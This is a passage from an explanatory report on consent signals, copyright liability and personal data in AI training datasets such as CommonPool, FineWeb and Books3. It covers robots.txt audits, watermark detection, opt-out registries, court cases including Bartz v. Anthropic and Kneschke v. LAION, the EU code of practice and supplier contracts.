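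| Image metadata | Photographer, agency or camera | The original image file | Software can strip it out |
| Watermark | Photographer or agency | The picture | Detection software makes many mistakes |
| Opt-out registry | Whoever filed the request | A dated copy of the registry | Includes only people who knew about it |

Searching robots.txt for a crawler's name doesn't show whether the site blocks that crawler. In the startup sample, 98 files named GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, but only 11 sites blocked it from any of the pages Mehri and colleagues tested. Counting every mention as a refusal would have given about nine times as many refusals, so the user needs software that interprets the rules.

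The rules also name particular crawlers, and the user's download script will rarely be one of them. Lee and colleagues point out that someone downloading CommonPool's images doesn't identify as an AI crawler by default, so a rule against GPTBot doesn't name them. But an operator who bars GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot probably doesn't want an unnamed developer to train on the same pictures. The user should decide which crawler names to treat as covering their use, and publish the list.

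Terms of service need careful reading because "scraping" has no settled meaning. Common Crawl uses the word for downloading without authorisation, often with malicious intent, and calls its own work crawling. Lee and colleagues use it for automatic downloading from a list of links, which is what CommonPool's users do. Quoting a site's terms is safer than paraphrasing them.

### What researchers found in CommonPool

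Lee and colleagues checked CommonPool for most of these signals in 2025. They used two of its smaller versions, of 12.8 million and 128 million rows, and kept the rows with English captions whose images they could still download. That left 4.8 million and 47.7 million images.

To find copyright claims, they searched the captions for notices such as "©" and "copr.", then used text-recognition software to look for the same notices in the images. They also checked the copyright field in each file's EXIF metadata, which cameras and editing software store in image files. In the larger version, 1.22 million images (2.55%) had at least one of these. The full CommonPool is 100 times as large, so the paper's estimate is about 122 million English samples with a copyright claim.

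The smaller version gave almost the same share, 2.56%. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the smaller version is a subset of the larger one.

About nine in ten of the matches came from the metadata. In the smaller version, the caption search found 10,585 images, the text-recognition search 4,307 and the metadata search 108,951. Together they found 123,096 different images, so fewer than 750 appeared in more than one search. A user who checked only the captions, which requires no downloading, would have found 9% of the total.

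The 122 million are claims of ownership, which aren't necessarily refusals of AI training. A photographer who allows free reuse may also fill in the copyright field. The estimate probably undercounts claims, because it leaves out captions in other languages and images that no longer load. Metadata can also disappear before anyone checks it. Boniface de Champris (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, an article on a technology-industry site that opposes metadata opt-outs, says websites routinely strip it.

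Two researchers read the terms of service of the 50 domains that supplied the most images. In the smaller version, 60% of the samples from these domains came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. Most of those terms don't mention AI. Terms that prohibit both scraping and AI use covered 3.2% of the samples.

The 50 domains supplied about 44% of the English samples, so the finding directly covers about 26% of those samples (60% of 44%). The team did not read the terms of the other domains. Nearly half of the samples from the 50 domains came from content delivery networks or website hosting services. A user can't learn from the terms of amazonaws.com, for example, what the photographer's own website permits, and CommonPool doesn't include that website's address.

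Watermarks were the hardest signal to check. The team looked at 955 random CommonPool images and found watermarks on 106 (11%), which implies a share of 9% to 13% in the whole pool. They then tested four detectors on these images and on a standard test set. The table gives each detector's F1 score (out of 100), which combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of watermarks found.

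| Detector | Standard test | CommonPool images |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, trained on watermarks | 96.7 | 46.8 |
| MobileViTv2, trained on watermarks | 88.5 | 19.2 |
| RolmOCR | 66.3 | 54.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.7 | 52.7 |

YOLOv8 flagged about 129 of the CommonPool images as watermarked. Of these, 55 had a watermark, and it missed the other 51 watermarked images. Its overall accuracy was 86.9%, lower than the 88.9% that would result from flagging no images at all.

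Part of the drop came from watermarks being rarer in the CommonPool images than in the standard test, where half the images had them. False alarms lower the score more when watermarks are rare, so YOLOv8 would have scored about 89 on the CommonPool images even with the same error rates as on the standard test. The rest of the drop, to 46.8, came from higher error rates on web images, where the detectors often mistook other text for a watermark.

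Some datasets come with a watermark score for each image, but these scores can be unreliable. Lee and colleagues examined 1,308 images from LAION-5B and found that the dataset's score, at the usual cut-off, caught about half of the watermarked ones. Only a third of the images it flagged had a watermark. Someone who filters by that score can report doing so, but can't say that the remaining images have no watermarks. Looking at a random sample would be more reliable. If 33 of 300 images had watermarks, the 95% confidence interval for the share of watermarked images in the whole dataset would be about 8% to 15%.

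### Refusals that came after the crawl

Common Crawl says that CCBot obeys robots.txt, but many CommonPool images are on servers that bar it. Lee and colleagues retrieved 81,273 robots.txt files, which covered about 1.13 million samples from the 50 largest domains. Of those samples, 314,000 (28%) were on servers that barred CCBot from everything. Lee and colleagues write that CCBot is mentioned in "353K robots.txt", but that figure counts samples, not files.

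Lee and colleagues suggest that operators added these rules after Common Crawl had archived their pages. That probably explains many of the rules, but CCBot rarely fetches images, so an image server could also have barred it all along without CCBot breaking any rule. An archived robots.txt from the time would help to distinguish the two cases, if CCBot ever requested one from that server.

OpenAI announced GPTBot in the summer of 2023, after CommonPool's curators had finished downloading images that March. No site operator could have barred GPTBot by name in time to affect CommonPool, yet by 2025, 538,000 samples (48%) were on servers that barred it completely. A user of the dataset can therefore truthfully report that the collector obeyed the rules in force at the time, while training on material from many sites that now refuse.

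*Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, found that the share of tokens covered by robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost none to more than 5% between April 2023 and April 2024 in text datasets such as C4. Among the most actively maintained domains, these restrictions covered over a quarter of the tokens. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4 and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt.

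Newer measurements depend heavily on which sites the researchers examined. The figures for news publishers come from a live page by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

| Sites | When | Share that block GPTBot |
|---|---|---|
| 569 startup websites | October 2026 | 1.9% |
| The million most popular websites | August and September 2025 | 10.6% |
| About 500 news publishers | Undated | 38.1% |

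These percentages show that a dataset's rate of refusal depends on what it contains, but they don't show a trend, because the samples and the definitions of a block differ. A dataset of news articles will include many more refusals than one of company websites. According to IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, 41.3% of news publishers blocked CCBot, the highest share for any crawler it tracks, although about half blocked no AI crawler.

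Some publishers also block web archives to keep AI companies from getting their content that way. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that The New York Times, The Guardian and USA Today Co. had started doing this earlier in the year. These blocks will leave fewer independent copies of recent news for users who rely on the Wayback Machine to check Common Crawl pages.

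### Three ways to treat a later refusal

The first option is to apply only the refusals that existed on the crawl date. This requires no extra work if the collector obeyed robots.txt, and the dataset stays the same for everyone who uses it. But the user is making a new copy for a new purpose, and could easily check whether a site has since refused. If the dataset is a table of URLs, this option doesn't cover the user's own download, which is subject to today's rules.

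The second option is to apply later refusals retroactively, as the developers of Apertus did. For the first version, described in *Apertus* (2025), they listed popular AI crawlers and removed FineWeb and FineWeb-2 material from websites that had opted out of being crawled by them. English data lost more tokens than data in the other languages. Adding up such losses by crawler would count some of them more than once, since 86% of the news publishers that block GPTBot also block ClaudeBot.

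In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) exclude a page's copies from earlier crawls if its owner has since opted out. They also applied this rule to MINT-1T, a dataset of web pages with their images, which removed about 2% of the data. They calculated that a stricter rule, keeping only domains in their database of robots.txt files, would have removed about 96%.

The gap between 2% and 96% shows how much of MINT-1T came from sites whose wishes the team didn't know. Keeping that material may be reasonable, but the record shouldn't describe it as collected with consent.

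Retroactive filtering works only if the dataset kept the page addresses. Some datasets, such as CommonPool, give only an image server's address. For these, Xu and colleagues record that filtering by domain isn't technically possible, and they do not treat the hosting company as the owner.

Besides reducing the number of tokens, removing every site that refuses AI crawlers could leave a larger share of unreliable news in the data. Mehri and colleagues cite research by Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, who found that reputable news sites restrict these crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. Two teams that filter in different years will get different datasets, so each needs to save its exclusion list. A clear record would read: "We removed all pages from domains whose robots.txt barred any of these nine crawlers on 12 November 2026."

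The third option is to leave out web data whose status is unclear. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* used only permissively licensed sources and created most of its new Dutch collections with partner organisations or by adding synthetic text. Working with an organisation makes it possible to ask for consent, but the organisation can't always consent for the people its documents mention. The corpus also reuses material from Common Crawl and other large collections, so part of it still depends on upstream licence claims.

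This approach excludes far more data. The corpus has about 36 billion Dutch tokens, 207 billion English, 48 billion German and Danish combined, and 232 billion of code. The total, 523 billion tokens, is less than 3% of FineWeb's 18.5 trillion.

For a text dataset that includes page addresses, the second option takes so little work that a user who chooses the first should explain why. The third suits projects that need permission for everything they use and can manage with much less text.

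### Registries and Common Crawl's opt-out ledger

An opt-out registry lists refusals in one place, so the user doesn't have to visit each site. In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) began publishing a list of every legal opt-out request it had received, because many users of its data didn't know about them. According to the trade publication Press Gazette, the list includes the BBC, The Guardian and the Financial Times.

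A FineWeb user can check each row's web address against the list and remove the matches. This is worth doing because Common Crawl doesn't delete pages from published archives, so a publisher on the list may still have years of articles in the dataset. But the list covers only legal requests, so a site that refused only through robots.txt won't be on it, and outsiders can't easily check whether Common Crawl has included every request.

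Users should save a dated copy of Common Crawl's opt-out registry. Common Crawl has marked one copy of the registry's announcement as obsolete, but in September 2026 its main menu still linked to the post as "Opt-Out Ledger". The News/Media Alliance wants Common Crawl to add a warning to the registry that unauthorised use of the content breaches its terms.

Registries can also close. Keller (2026), in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*, reports that Spawning's Do Not Train registry and its ai.txt format were discontinued after the company apparently stopped operating in the summer of 2025. A dataset card with the line "we honour the Do Not Train registry" may therefore describe a check nobody can repeat. The card should give the date of the check and the number of rows removed.

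### Signals that software can read

EU copyright law allows some mining of web content unless the rightsholder has reserved that right, for instance in machine-readable form. IPTC counts at least ten technical signals that publishers can now use for this. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, introduced Content Signals in September 2025. Site operators add a line to robots.txt that allows or refuses search, use as input for AI answers, and AI training. Ordinary robots.txt rules cover only whether a crawler may fetch a page, whereas this line covers how the page may be used afterwards. Mehri and colleagues found such lines on 26 of their 569 startup sites.

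Other signals are attached to the image. IPTC's photo metadata has a field for whether the owner permits data mining, which is copied with the file. Anyone who downloads images should read that field before resizing or converting the files, because either step can erase it.

Only 4% of the news publishers that block GPTBot also have a file in the TDM Reservation Protocol, a format for reserving rights under EU law. But eight of the nine publishers with such a file also block at least one AI crawler in robots.txt, so checking robots.txt would find most of the news sites that use the newer protocol.

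Attempts to agree on a single standard have stalled. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the robots.txt standard, set up a group in January 2025 to define a common vocabulary for AI preferences. Keller, who edits the group's draft, reports that publishers wanted the vocabulary to cover AI-generated summaries, but AI developers resisted. By the end of 2025, the draft had shrunk to two categories: training foundation models and traditional search. The August 2026 version, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), still carries a warning that its contents don't reflect consensus. The companion draft on how to attach preferences to web content has expired, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page.

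The European Commission has been trying to get stakeholders to agree on a list of signals that AI developers should obey. De Champris writes that participants disagreed at the first workshop in June 2026 and that the Commission then delayed the second. In October, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) still listed the lack of an agreed standard as a problem and proposed an EU registry of opt-outs.

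The European Commission is also finishing a study of a registry that would use digital fingerprints, according to its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026). A fingerprint identifies a work by its content wherever it appears, whereas robots.txt applies only to one site. If the New York Times barred every crawler from its own website, a crawler could still copy its welfare article from macdougal.com. With a fingerprint, a developer could recognise the article there. The proposed registry is for rightsholders, however, so the photographer could use it to refuse training on Maria's portrait, but Maria could do so only if she owned the rights.

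## Who is responsible for copyright along the chain

Nearly everyone who handles a dataset makes a copy of it, so a rightsholder whose work is in it can often choose whom to sue. Each person who makes a copy needs the rightsholder's permission or a legal exception, and an exception that covers one person doesn't automatically cover the next.

### Who copies what

| Act | Who does it | What they copy |
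|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Common Crawl | The photographer's page, with the alt-text and the link to Maria's portrait |
| Hosting | Common Crawl and Hugging Face | The archives and text datasets they store and supply to the public |
| Filtering | CommonPool's curators | The portrait, which they download to score it |
| Publishing a URL table | CommonPool's curators | The alt-text, but not the portrait |
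| Downloading | The developer | The portrait from its server, or a text dataset from Hugging Face |
| Training | The developer | Working copies in the computer's memory, and perhaps parts of the work in the finished model |

Even if someone else did the scraping, the developer still has to account for its own copies, including any text downloaded from Hugging Face.

Courts disagree about whether a finished model contains copies. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. It held that the model contained copies of song lyrics it had memorised, which users could retrieve with simple prompts. The same month, the High Court in London held in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that an image generator that doesn't store its training pictures isn't itself an infringing copy.

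In both the US and the EU, a platform that hosts files for other people is generally not liable for an infringing upload if it didn't know about the infringement and removes the file promptly after a complaint. Hugging Face can rely on this rule for datasets that its users upload. A developer who downloads one of them to train a model can't, because the developer is using the material rather than storing it for someone else.

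### Whether "we took it from a public dataset" is a defence

In the United States, a person can infringe copyright without knowing that the material was protected or that the supplier had no right to share it.

Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup, was held liable for copyright infringement even though it got its training data through a contractor. Ross wanted to train a search tool for lawyers, but Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, refused it a licence. Ross then bought about 25,000 question-and-answer memos from the contractor, LegalEase, which had used Westlaw's case summaries to write them. In February 2025, the trial judge found that Ross had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright in more than 2,000 of those summaries, and rejected its defence that the infringement was innocent. The Third Circuit appeals court has since ruled against Ross too. According to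 Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

For works registered in time, US courts can award statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work without proof of loss. They can raise the award to as much as $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful, or lower it to as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to suspect it. If all 196,640 books in Books3 qualified, the normal minimum would be about $147 million, and the minimum for an innocent infringer would be about $39 million.

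Few users of web text could qualify for the lower figure on everything they use, because a defendant generally can't claim innocent infringement of a published work that carried a proper copyright notice. Many web pages have such a notice, as the welfare article from macdougal.com did.

EU law similarly distinguishes liability for infringement from liability for damages. A court can order an infringer to stop whether or not they were at fault. Infringers owe damages if they knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that they were infringing. German courts set a high standard of care and expect anyone who uses a photograph to check the chain of permissions back to the photographer. A developer who trusted a dataset card would struggle to meet that standard.

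Since knowledge matters in both systems, a user's documentation can help or hurt in court. A dated record of checks supports a claim of good faith, but if the record describes a source as pirated and the user trains on it anyway, it is evidence of wilful infringement. Not checking whether a source is pirated is no safer when the answer is already public, as it was for Books3.

### Books3, a pirate library with an MIT label

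Shawn Presser released Books3 in 2020 to give independent developers books like those he believed OpenAI was using. The Pile's curators wrote in their paper that Books3 came from "a copy of the contents of the Bibliotik private tracker". Bibliotik was a members-only site for sharing pirated e-books. Anyone who read the paper and looked up Bibliotik could have learned where the books came from.

The files nevertheless circulated under an MIT licence, which could cover at most Presser's own work in converting the books to plain text.

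Each reuse made the origin less visible. In February 2023, Meta listed Books3 among the training data for its first Llama model. Two months later, the company Together and its partners released RedPajama, an open imitation of Llama's training data that included the same books. MosaicML, a company that trains models for businesses, then listed "RedPajama - Books" as a source for its MPT-7B model. Neither "Books3" nor "Bibliotik" appeared in that list. Bloomberg and EleutherAI had also trained models on data that included Books3.

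In August 2023, the Danish Rights Alliance got the main host to take the file down. Hugging Face's copy went offline later that year. Neither step affected the copies that developers already had.

### What the court held in Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was among the companies that downloaded Books3. Three authors sued it in 2024. In June 2025, William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled separately on the training and on how Anthropic had obtained the books.

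Alsup held that training was fair use. Courts decide fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the work's market. Alsup found training "exceedingly transformative", meaning it served a very different purpose from the books. The authors suing Anthropic had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought.

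Anthropic downloaded Books3 in early 2021, and the engineer who did it knew that the books were unauthorised copies. It later took at least five million files from Library Genesis and two million from Pirate Library Mirror, and kept them as a general library whether or not it trained on them. Judge Alsup held that training was fair use but building this pirated library was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025).

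Alsup doubted that training could justify pirating books a developer could have bought. He called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if the developer trains on the books immediately and then deletes them.

The parties settled before trial for $1.5 billion. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that a judge gave final approval in July 2026 and set aside about $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers. The agreement covers about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,100 each, about four times the statutory minimum.

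Books3 contributed little to that sum. When Alsup allowed the authors to sue as a class, he included the books from the two larger pirate libraries but left out Books3, because its files were too hard to match to particular works and owners. An author whose book was only in Books3 therefore got nothing from the settlement but kept their own claim. The settlement sets no precedent, and no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning about pirated copies.

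### Companies that took the books from someone else's dataset

The suit against MosaicML and its owner, Databricks, tests the downstream user's position most directly. PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) reports that MosaicML has admitted downloading Books3 and RedPajama's books. Both sides have asked Judge Charles Breyer to decide the main issues without a trial, and he will hear their arguments on 18 December 2026.

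Authors have brought similar suits against Nvidia, Apple and Salesforce, alleging that these companies got Books3 through The Pile or RedPajama. A separate group, including the journalist John Carreyrou, tried to sue several companies at once. According to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*, a judge told them to bring separate cases against Anthropic, Apple, Google, Perplexity, Nvidia and xAI.

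Meta has already won one such case. It downloaded Books3 and, later, much larger pirate collections. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another California judge, Vince Chhabria, held that training Llama on thirteen authors' books was fair use. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found the use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence of it. Chhabria also judged the downloads by their eventual purpose, training, whereas Alsup had treated the pirated library as a separate use. He wrote that authors with better evidence might win. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the authors asked him in June 2026 for permission to appeal, arguing that judges had already issued differing rulings.

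The same disagreement has reached New York, where newspapers and authors are suing OpenAI. Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, argued in a brief to the court that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) replied for the other side that getting material from "unsavory sources" is not a distinct use and matters only through its effect on the market.

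In Sag's view, the court would ask whether a pirated download cost the author a sale, whereas Alsup considers the download an infringement before anyone trains a model. A developer who got the books through RedPajama has the same problem under either view, because the lost sale or unlawful copy is the same whoever compiled the dataset. Getting them through RedPajama might help to show that the infringement wasn't wilful, but MosaicML would have difficulty arguing that it never saw the name Books3, because it admits to having downloaded that dataset as well.

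### Europe's exceptions for text and data mining

The EU has a list of copyright exceptions instead of a general fair use rule. Two of them, both from the 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market, cover text and data mining, which is the automated analysis of material to find patterns and other information.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Research organisations and cultural institutions | Anyone, including companies |
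| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Condition on access | The user has lawful access to the work | The work is lawfully accessible |
| Can a rightsholder opt out? | No | Yes, in machine-readable form for online material |
| German version | Section 60d of the Copyright Act | Section 44b |

Both exceptions permit copying for mining, but not publishing the copies. A curator who relies on Article 4 to download and analyse web pages needs another legal basis to put the pages' full text on Hugging Face. Publishing a table of URLs avoids that problem, but links carry a smaller risk. In 2016, the EU Court of Justice held that a business that links to an unauthorised copy is presumed to know it is unauthorised, unless it can show otherwise.

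The condition about access is hard to apply to text datasets. Suppose a newspaper article was free to read on the newspaper's site, but a developer copies it from a dataset that the curator had no right to publish. The article was lawfully accessible on the site, but perhaps not in the dataset. In 2014, the same court held that the exception for private copying doesn't cover copies made from an unlawful source. No court has settled whether that reasoning extends to mining a published dataset, so the developer can't safely assume that Article 4 applies.

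### Kneschke v. LAION and the commercial user

The German non-profit association LAION published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image links with descriptions. Photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION after finding one of his pictures in its data. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces the German Federal Court's account of the case.

LAION started from a US dataset of image addresses and descriptions. In the second half of 2021, it downloaded each image, used software to check whether the description matched, and kept the links to those that did. One of the images was a preview of Kneschke's photograph on a stock agency's website. The agency's terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

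The Hamburg appeal court ruled for LAION in December 2025. It agreed with Kneschke that the download was a copy, although LAION published only a link, but held that both exceptions applied. The court counted testing whether an image matches its description as mining, so it didn't have to decide whether training a model is. The agency's prohibition had no effect under Section 44b, because Kneschke had not shown that software could read such ordinary-language terms in 2021. Under Section 60d, LAION counted as a research organisation even though companies could also use its dataset. *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes this research exception as broad and unrestricted.

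LAION's research exception doesn't protect a company that trains on the images LAION links to. The company makes its own copies when it downloads the images from the servers that host them. If it does this for commercial purposes, it can't use Section 60d and has to rely on Section 44b, which means respecting any opt-outs that apply to its own download.

The Hamburg ruling on opt-outs may not help a company much if it downloads the same photograph today. The court's finding concerned what software could read in 2021. A model in 2026 can read a sentence that forbids bots, so the company would have a harder time arguing that the prohibition isn't machine-readable.

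A company also can't simply set up a non-profit to do its collecting. The directive excludes a research organisation if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to the results. A company doesn't trigger that exclusion by downloading what an independent association offers to everybody, but it gains no exception of its own.

Kneschke took the case to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard it on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report, the presiding judge confirmed that the download was a copy and that the question is whether LAION had a justification. Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION hadn't mined anything, since it compared one picture with one text at a time rather than analysing a mass of data. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining. The judge said the court might first have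 to refer questions to the EU Court of Justice. The decision is due on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), and could therefore be a referral rather than a final ruling.

### What the EU Court has decided in Like Company v. Google

The EU Court of Justice has not yet ruled in this case, its first on generative AI, but one of its advocates general has given an opinion. The judges often follow these independent advisers but don't have to.

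Like Company, which runs Hungarian websites, says that Google used its articles to train the Gemini chatbot and to answer users' questions. It relies on press publishers' special right over online uses of their articles. In November 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the Court of Justice of the EU to reject the two questions about training. The court's press release in Spanish, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives as reasons that there was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

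Szpunar answered the training questions anyway, while reserving the right to change his mind in later cases. In his view, Article 4 generally permits training a large language model on protected works. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the two limits Szpunar set. Developers may not take material from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, or break through technical protection. They must also respect opt-outs. He accepted robots.txt as a valid opt-out, and thought even a reservation in a site's terms could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

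If the judges agree with the opinion, a developer who took Books3 from Hugging Face couldn't rely on Article 4, at least once the dataset's pirate origin was easy to discover. A developer using a dataset such as FineWeb would have a stronger case, since Common Crawl isn't an obviously illegal source, but it would still matter whether and when a given site had opted out.

*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly license articles for chatbot answers by leaving them freely accessible. That part of the opinion concerns articles that a chatbot fetches live, but it weakens any claim that an open page amounts to permission.

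The Munich judgment against OpenAI supports the opposite view on training. According to the summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025), a database of Bavarian law, the court held that Section 44b covers the copies made to build a training dataset but not those made while training the model. Section 44b would then protect a curator but not a developer who trains on the same dataset. OpenAI's appeal is pending, and the EU court's answer would override the Munich court's if the two conflict.

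### The due-diligence measure that the EU code lost

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models, such as large language models, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice that shows how to do this. Across its drafts, they took three different approaches to data that someone else had collected.

| Version | What it asked about third-party datasets | What it would mean for a FineWeb user |
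|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Reasonable copyright due diligence | Investigate how Common Crawl and the curators dealt with copyright |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the crawler followed robots.txt | Find out whether CCBot obeyed the sites' rules |
| Final text, July 2025 | Nothing specific | No extra step |

Under the final text, signatories that crawl the web themselves or pay someone to do it still promise to follow robots.txt, not to bypass paywalls, and to exclude sites that courts or public authorities have found to be persistent infringers. Crawling a listed pirate site would therefore break a signatory's promise, but these crawling rules would not stop it from downloading the same books in a ready-made dataset.

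The drafters justified the shorter versions in general terms, as simpler and more proportionate, especially for small companies. Technology companies had complained that earlier drafts went beyond the AI Act, which requires a copyright policy but doesn't mention audits of suppliers. There is also a practical case for the shorter versions, since a small team can't investigate who owns billions of pages, and the collector may not know either.

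That is a good argument against the second draft's open-ended duty, but not against the third draft's, which asked for one piece of information. Common Crawl publishes the robots.txt files it fetched, so a FineWeb user could have met the third draft's duty for most of the data in an afternoon.

Rightsholders' groups called the final package a missed opportunity. The strongest part of their complaint is that it gives companies an incentive to get pages from someone else, because a company that crawls the same pages itself has more obligations under the code. Critics of AI companies use "data laundering" for a related practice, in which a non-profit collects material under a research exception and businesses then train on it.

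Defenders of the final text can reply that copyright law still applies. The code's copyright chapter states that it doesn't affect that law, and a company can sign the code, follow every measure and still lose an infringement suit. The AI Act's requirement for a copyright policy also isn't limited to pages that a company crawled itself, so a policy that ignored most of the company's training data would be hard to defend.

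The reply is right about liability, but a rightsholder can sue only after finding out about the use, and the summary of training data that the AI Act requires may not be detailed enough to show it. A due-diligence duty would have made companies check for copyright problems before training. Removing it left their legal risk unchanged and made it easier for them to skip that check.

### How contracts move the risk

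Suppliers of web data generally use their terms to pass copyright risk to the user. Common Crawl requires users to "respect the copyrights and other applicable rights of third parties", and it supplies the archive as is, without promising that it doesn't infringe anyone's rights. FineWeb's curators license their database under ODC-By, an open licence, and pass Common Crawl's conditions on by stating in the dataset card that its terms also apply.

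Open licences contain similar disclaimers. ODC-By "only governs the rights over the Database", not the individual contents. The CC-BY-4.0 licence on CommonPool's table offers no warranty of title or non-infringement. Even the MIT licence on Books3 disclaims any warranty of "noninfringement", so a developer who read it in full would have seen that it gave no assurance about copyright in the books.

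A developer who trains on FineWeb and loses a copyright suit would have little chance of recovering the money from the curators or from Common Crawl, because neither took payment for the data or promised that the text was free of copyright claims.

Paid data can come with two promises that free data lacks. A warranty is a statement that the supplier can be sued over if it is false. An indemnity is a promise to cover the customer's losses if a third party sues. A licence for a collection of books might include both: "Supplier warrants that it holds the rights needed to license the Data for model training, and will indemnify Customer against third-party claims that the Data infringes copyright."

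Qualifications can remove most of the value of a supplier's warranty. The phrase "to Supplier's knowledge" limits the warranty to what the supplier knew. A definition of "Data" that excludes "third-party content" may leave out the material the customer is worried about. Many contracts also cap the supplier's total liability at the fees paid.

Suppose a developer pays $100,000 for 1,000 books that the supplier had no right to license, under a contract that caps the supplier's indemnity at the price paid. If the books were registered in time, the minimum statutory damages in a US court would normally be $750,000. The supplier would owe the developer at most $100,000, and the developer would have to pay the remaining $650,000. The authors aren't parties to the contract, so they can sue the developer for the full amount whatever the contract says. If the supplier has gone out of business, the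 indemnity is worth nothing.

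## Who is responsible for personal data along the chain

Maria usually does not own the copyright in her portrait, so her protection comes from privacy law, which can apply to a developer as soon as they download the picture.

### What a user inherits with CommonPool

In 2025, Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool for personal information. They downloaded its smallest version that April with the standard settings and treated its 12.8 million rows as a random sample of the full pool, which is 1,000 times as large. They used software to read the text inside each image and to flag names, numbers and documents. The software often mistook random digits for ID numbers, so they checked the flagged documents by eye before counting them.

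They found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports and US social security numbers. One picture showed a child's passport. Another showed an unconscious child in hospital, with a caption giving the child's full name and condition.

A keyword search for résumés and cover letters led to 3,634 images that the researchers could download, of which 805 were legible and did not look fake. They looked for each person online and kept only those whose public profile matched the document on at least three details, which left 168. Multiplying by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 for the full pool, with a confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. Their figure of "at least 136,000" is the bottom of that range. The true number is probably higher because the search missed some documents and some applicants have no public profile. Some of the 168 gave a home address, a disability,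 or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

In a test of CommonPool's face blurring, Amazon's face detector checked 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them it found a face where CommonPool's tool had found none. A manual check found that 854 of these showed real people, and the rest were drawings or false alarms. That implies the tool missed real faces in 100 to 119 million images in the full pool. Most of the missed faces were smaller than about 20 by 20 pixels, so many would be hard to recognise. But 52 of the 854 images also came with a name, which scales to roughly 7 million images in the full pool.

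CommonPool's curators warned in their datasheet that sensitive data was "highly likely". A user who switches off the default blurring could use the face positions in the curators' table to cut out the faces. The download tool also saves the metadata inside each photograph. About 102,000 images in the smallest version had a location tag, and when the researchers extracted 5,000 of these again, 29% had precise coordinates. A user's download can therefore record where a picture was taken, which the curators' table doesn't show.

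Removal depended on people finding themselves in the data, with a search and opt-out tool from the now apparently defunct Spawning.

### When the user becomes a controller

The GDPR puts most of its duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. Processing includes collecting, storing and filtering data, and training on it. A developer who downloads CommonPool to train a model has decided the purpose and the method, and so is the controller of that copy even if the training never happens. A contractor who runs the download on the developer's instructions is a processor, with fewer duties.

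In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) explains that they apply both to companies that scrape and to companies that reuse datasets scraped by others, and that each party's role depends on the facts. A CommonPool user does both, reusing the curators' table and then scraping the images. According to Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, the consultation ran until 30 October, so the final text may differ.

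The GDPR covers organisations established in the EU, and others that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. European regulators have used it to fine Clearview AI, a US company that scraped photographs to build a face-recognition service. The GDPR may not cover a US laboratory that trains a model for its own research and offers nothing in Europe. A US company that sells an image generator to Europeans is much more likely to be covered, though it is debatable whether the law applies to how it trains the model.

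Unlike some US laws, the GDPR has no general exemption for public information, so Maria's portrait is personal data even though anyone could open the page.

### Finding a legal basis

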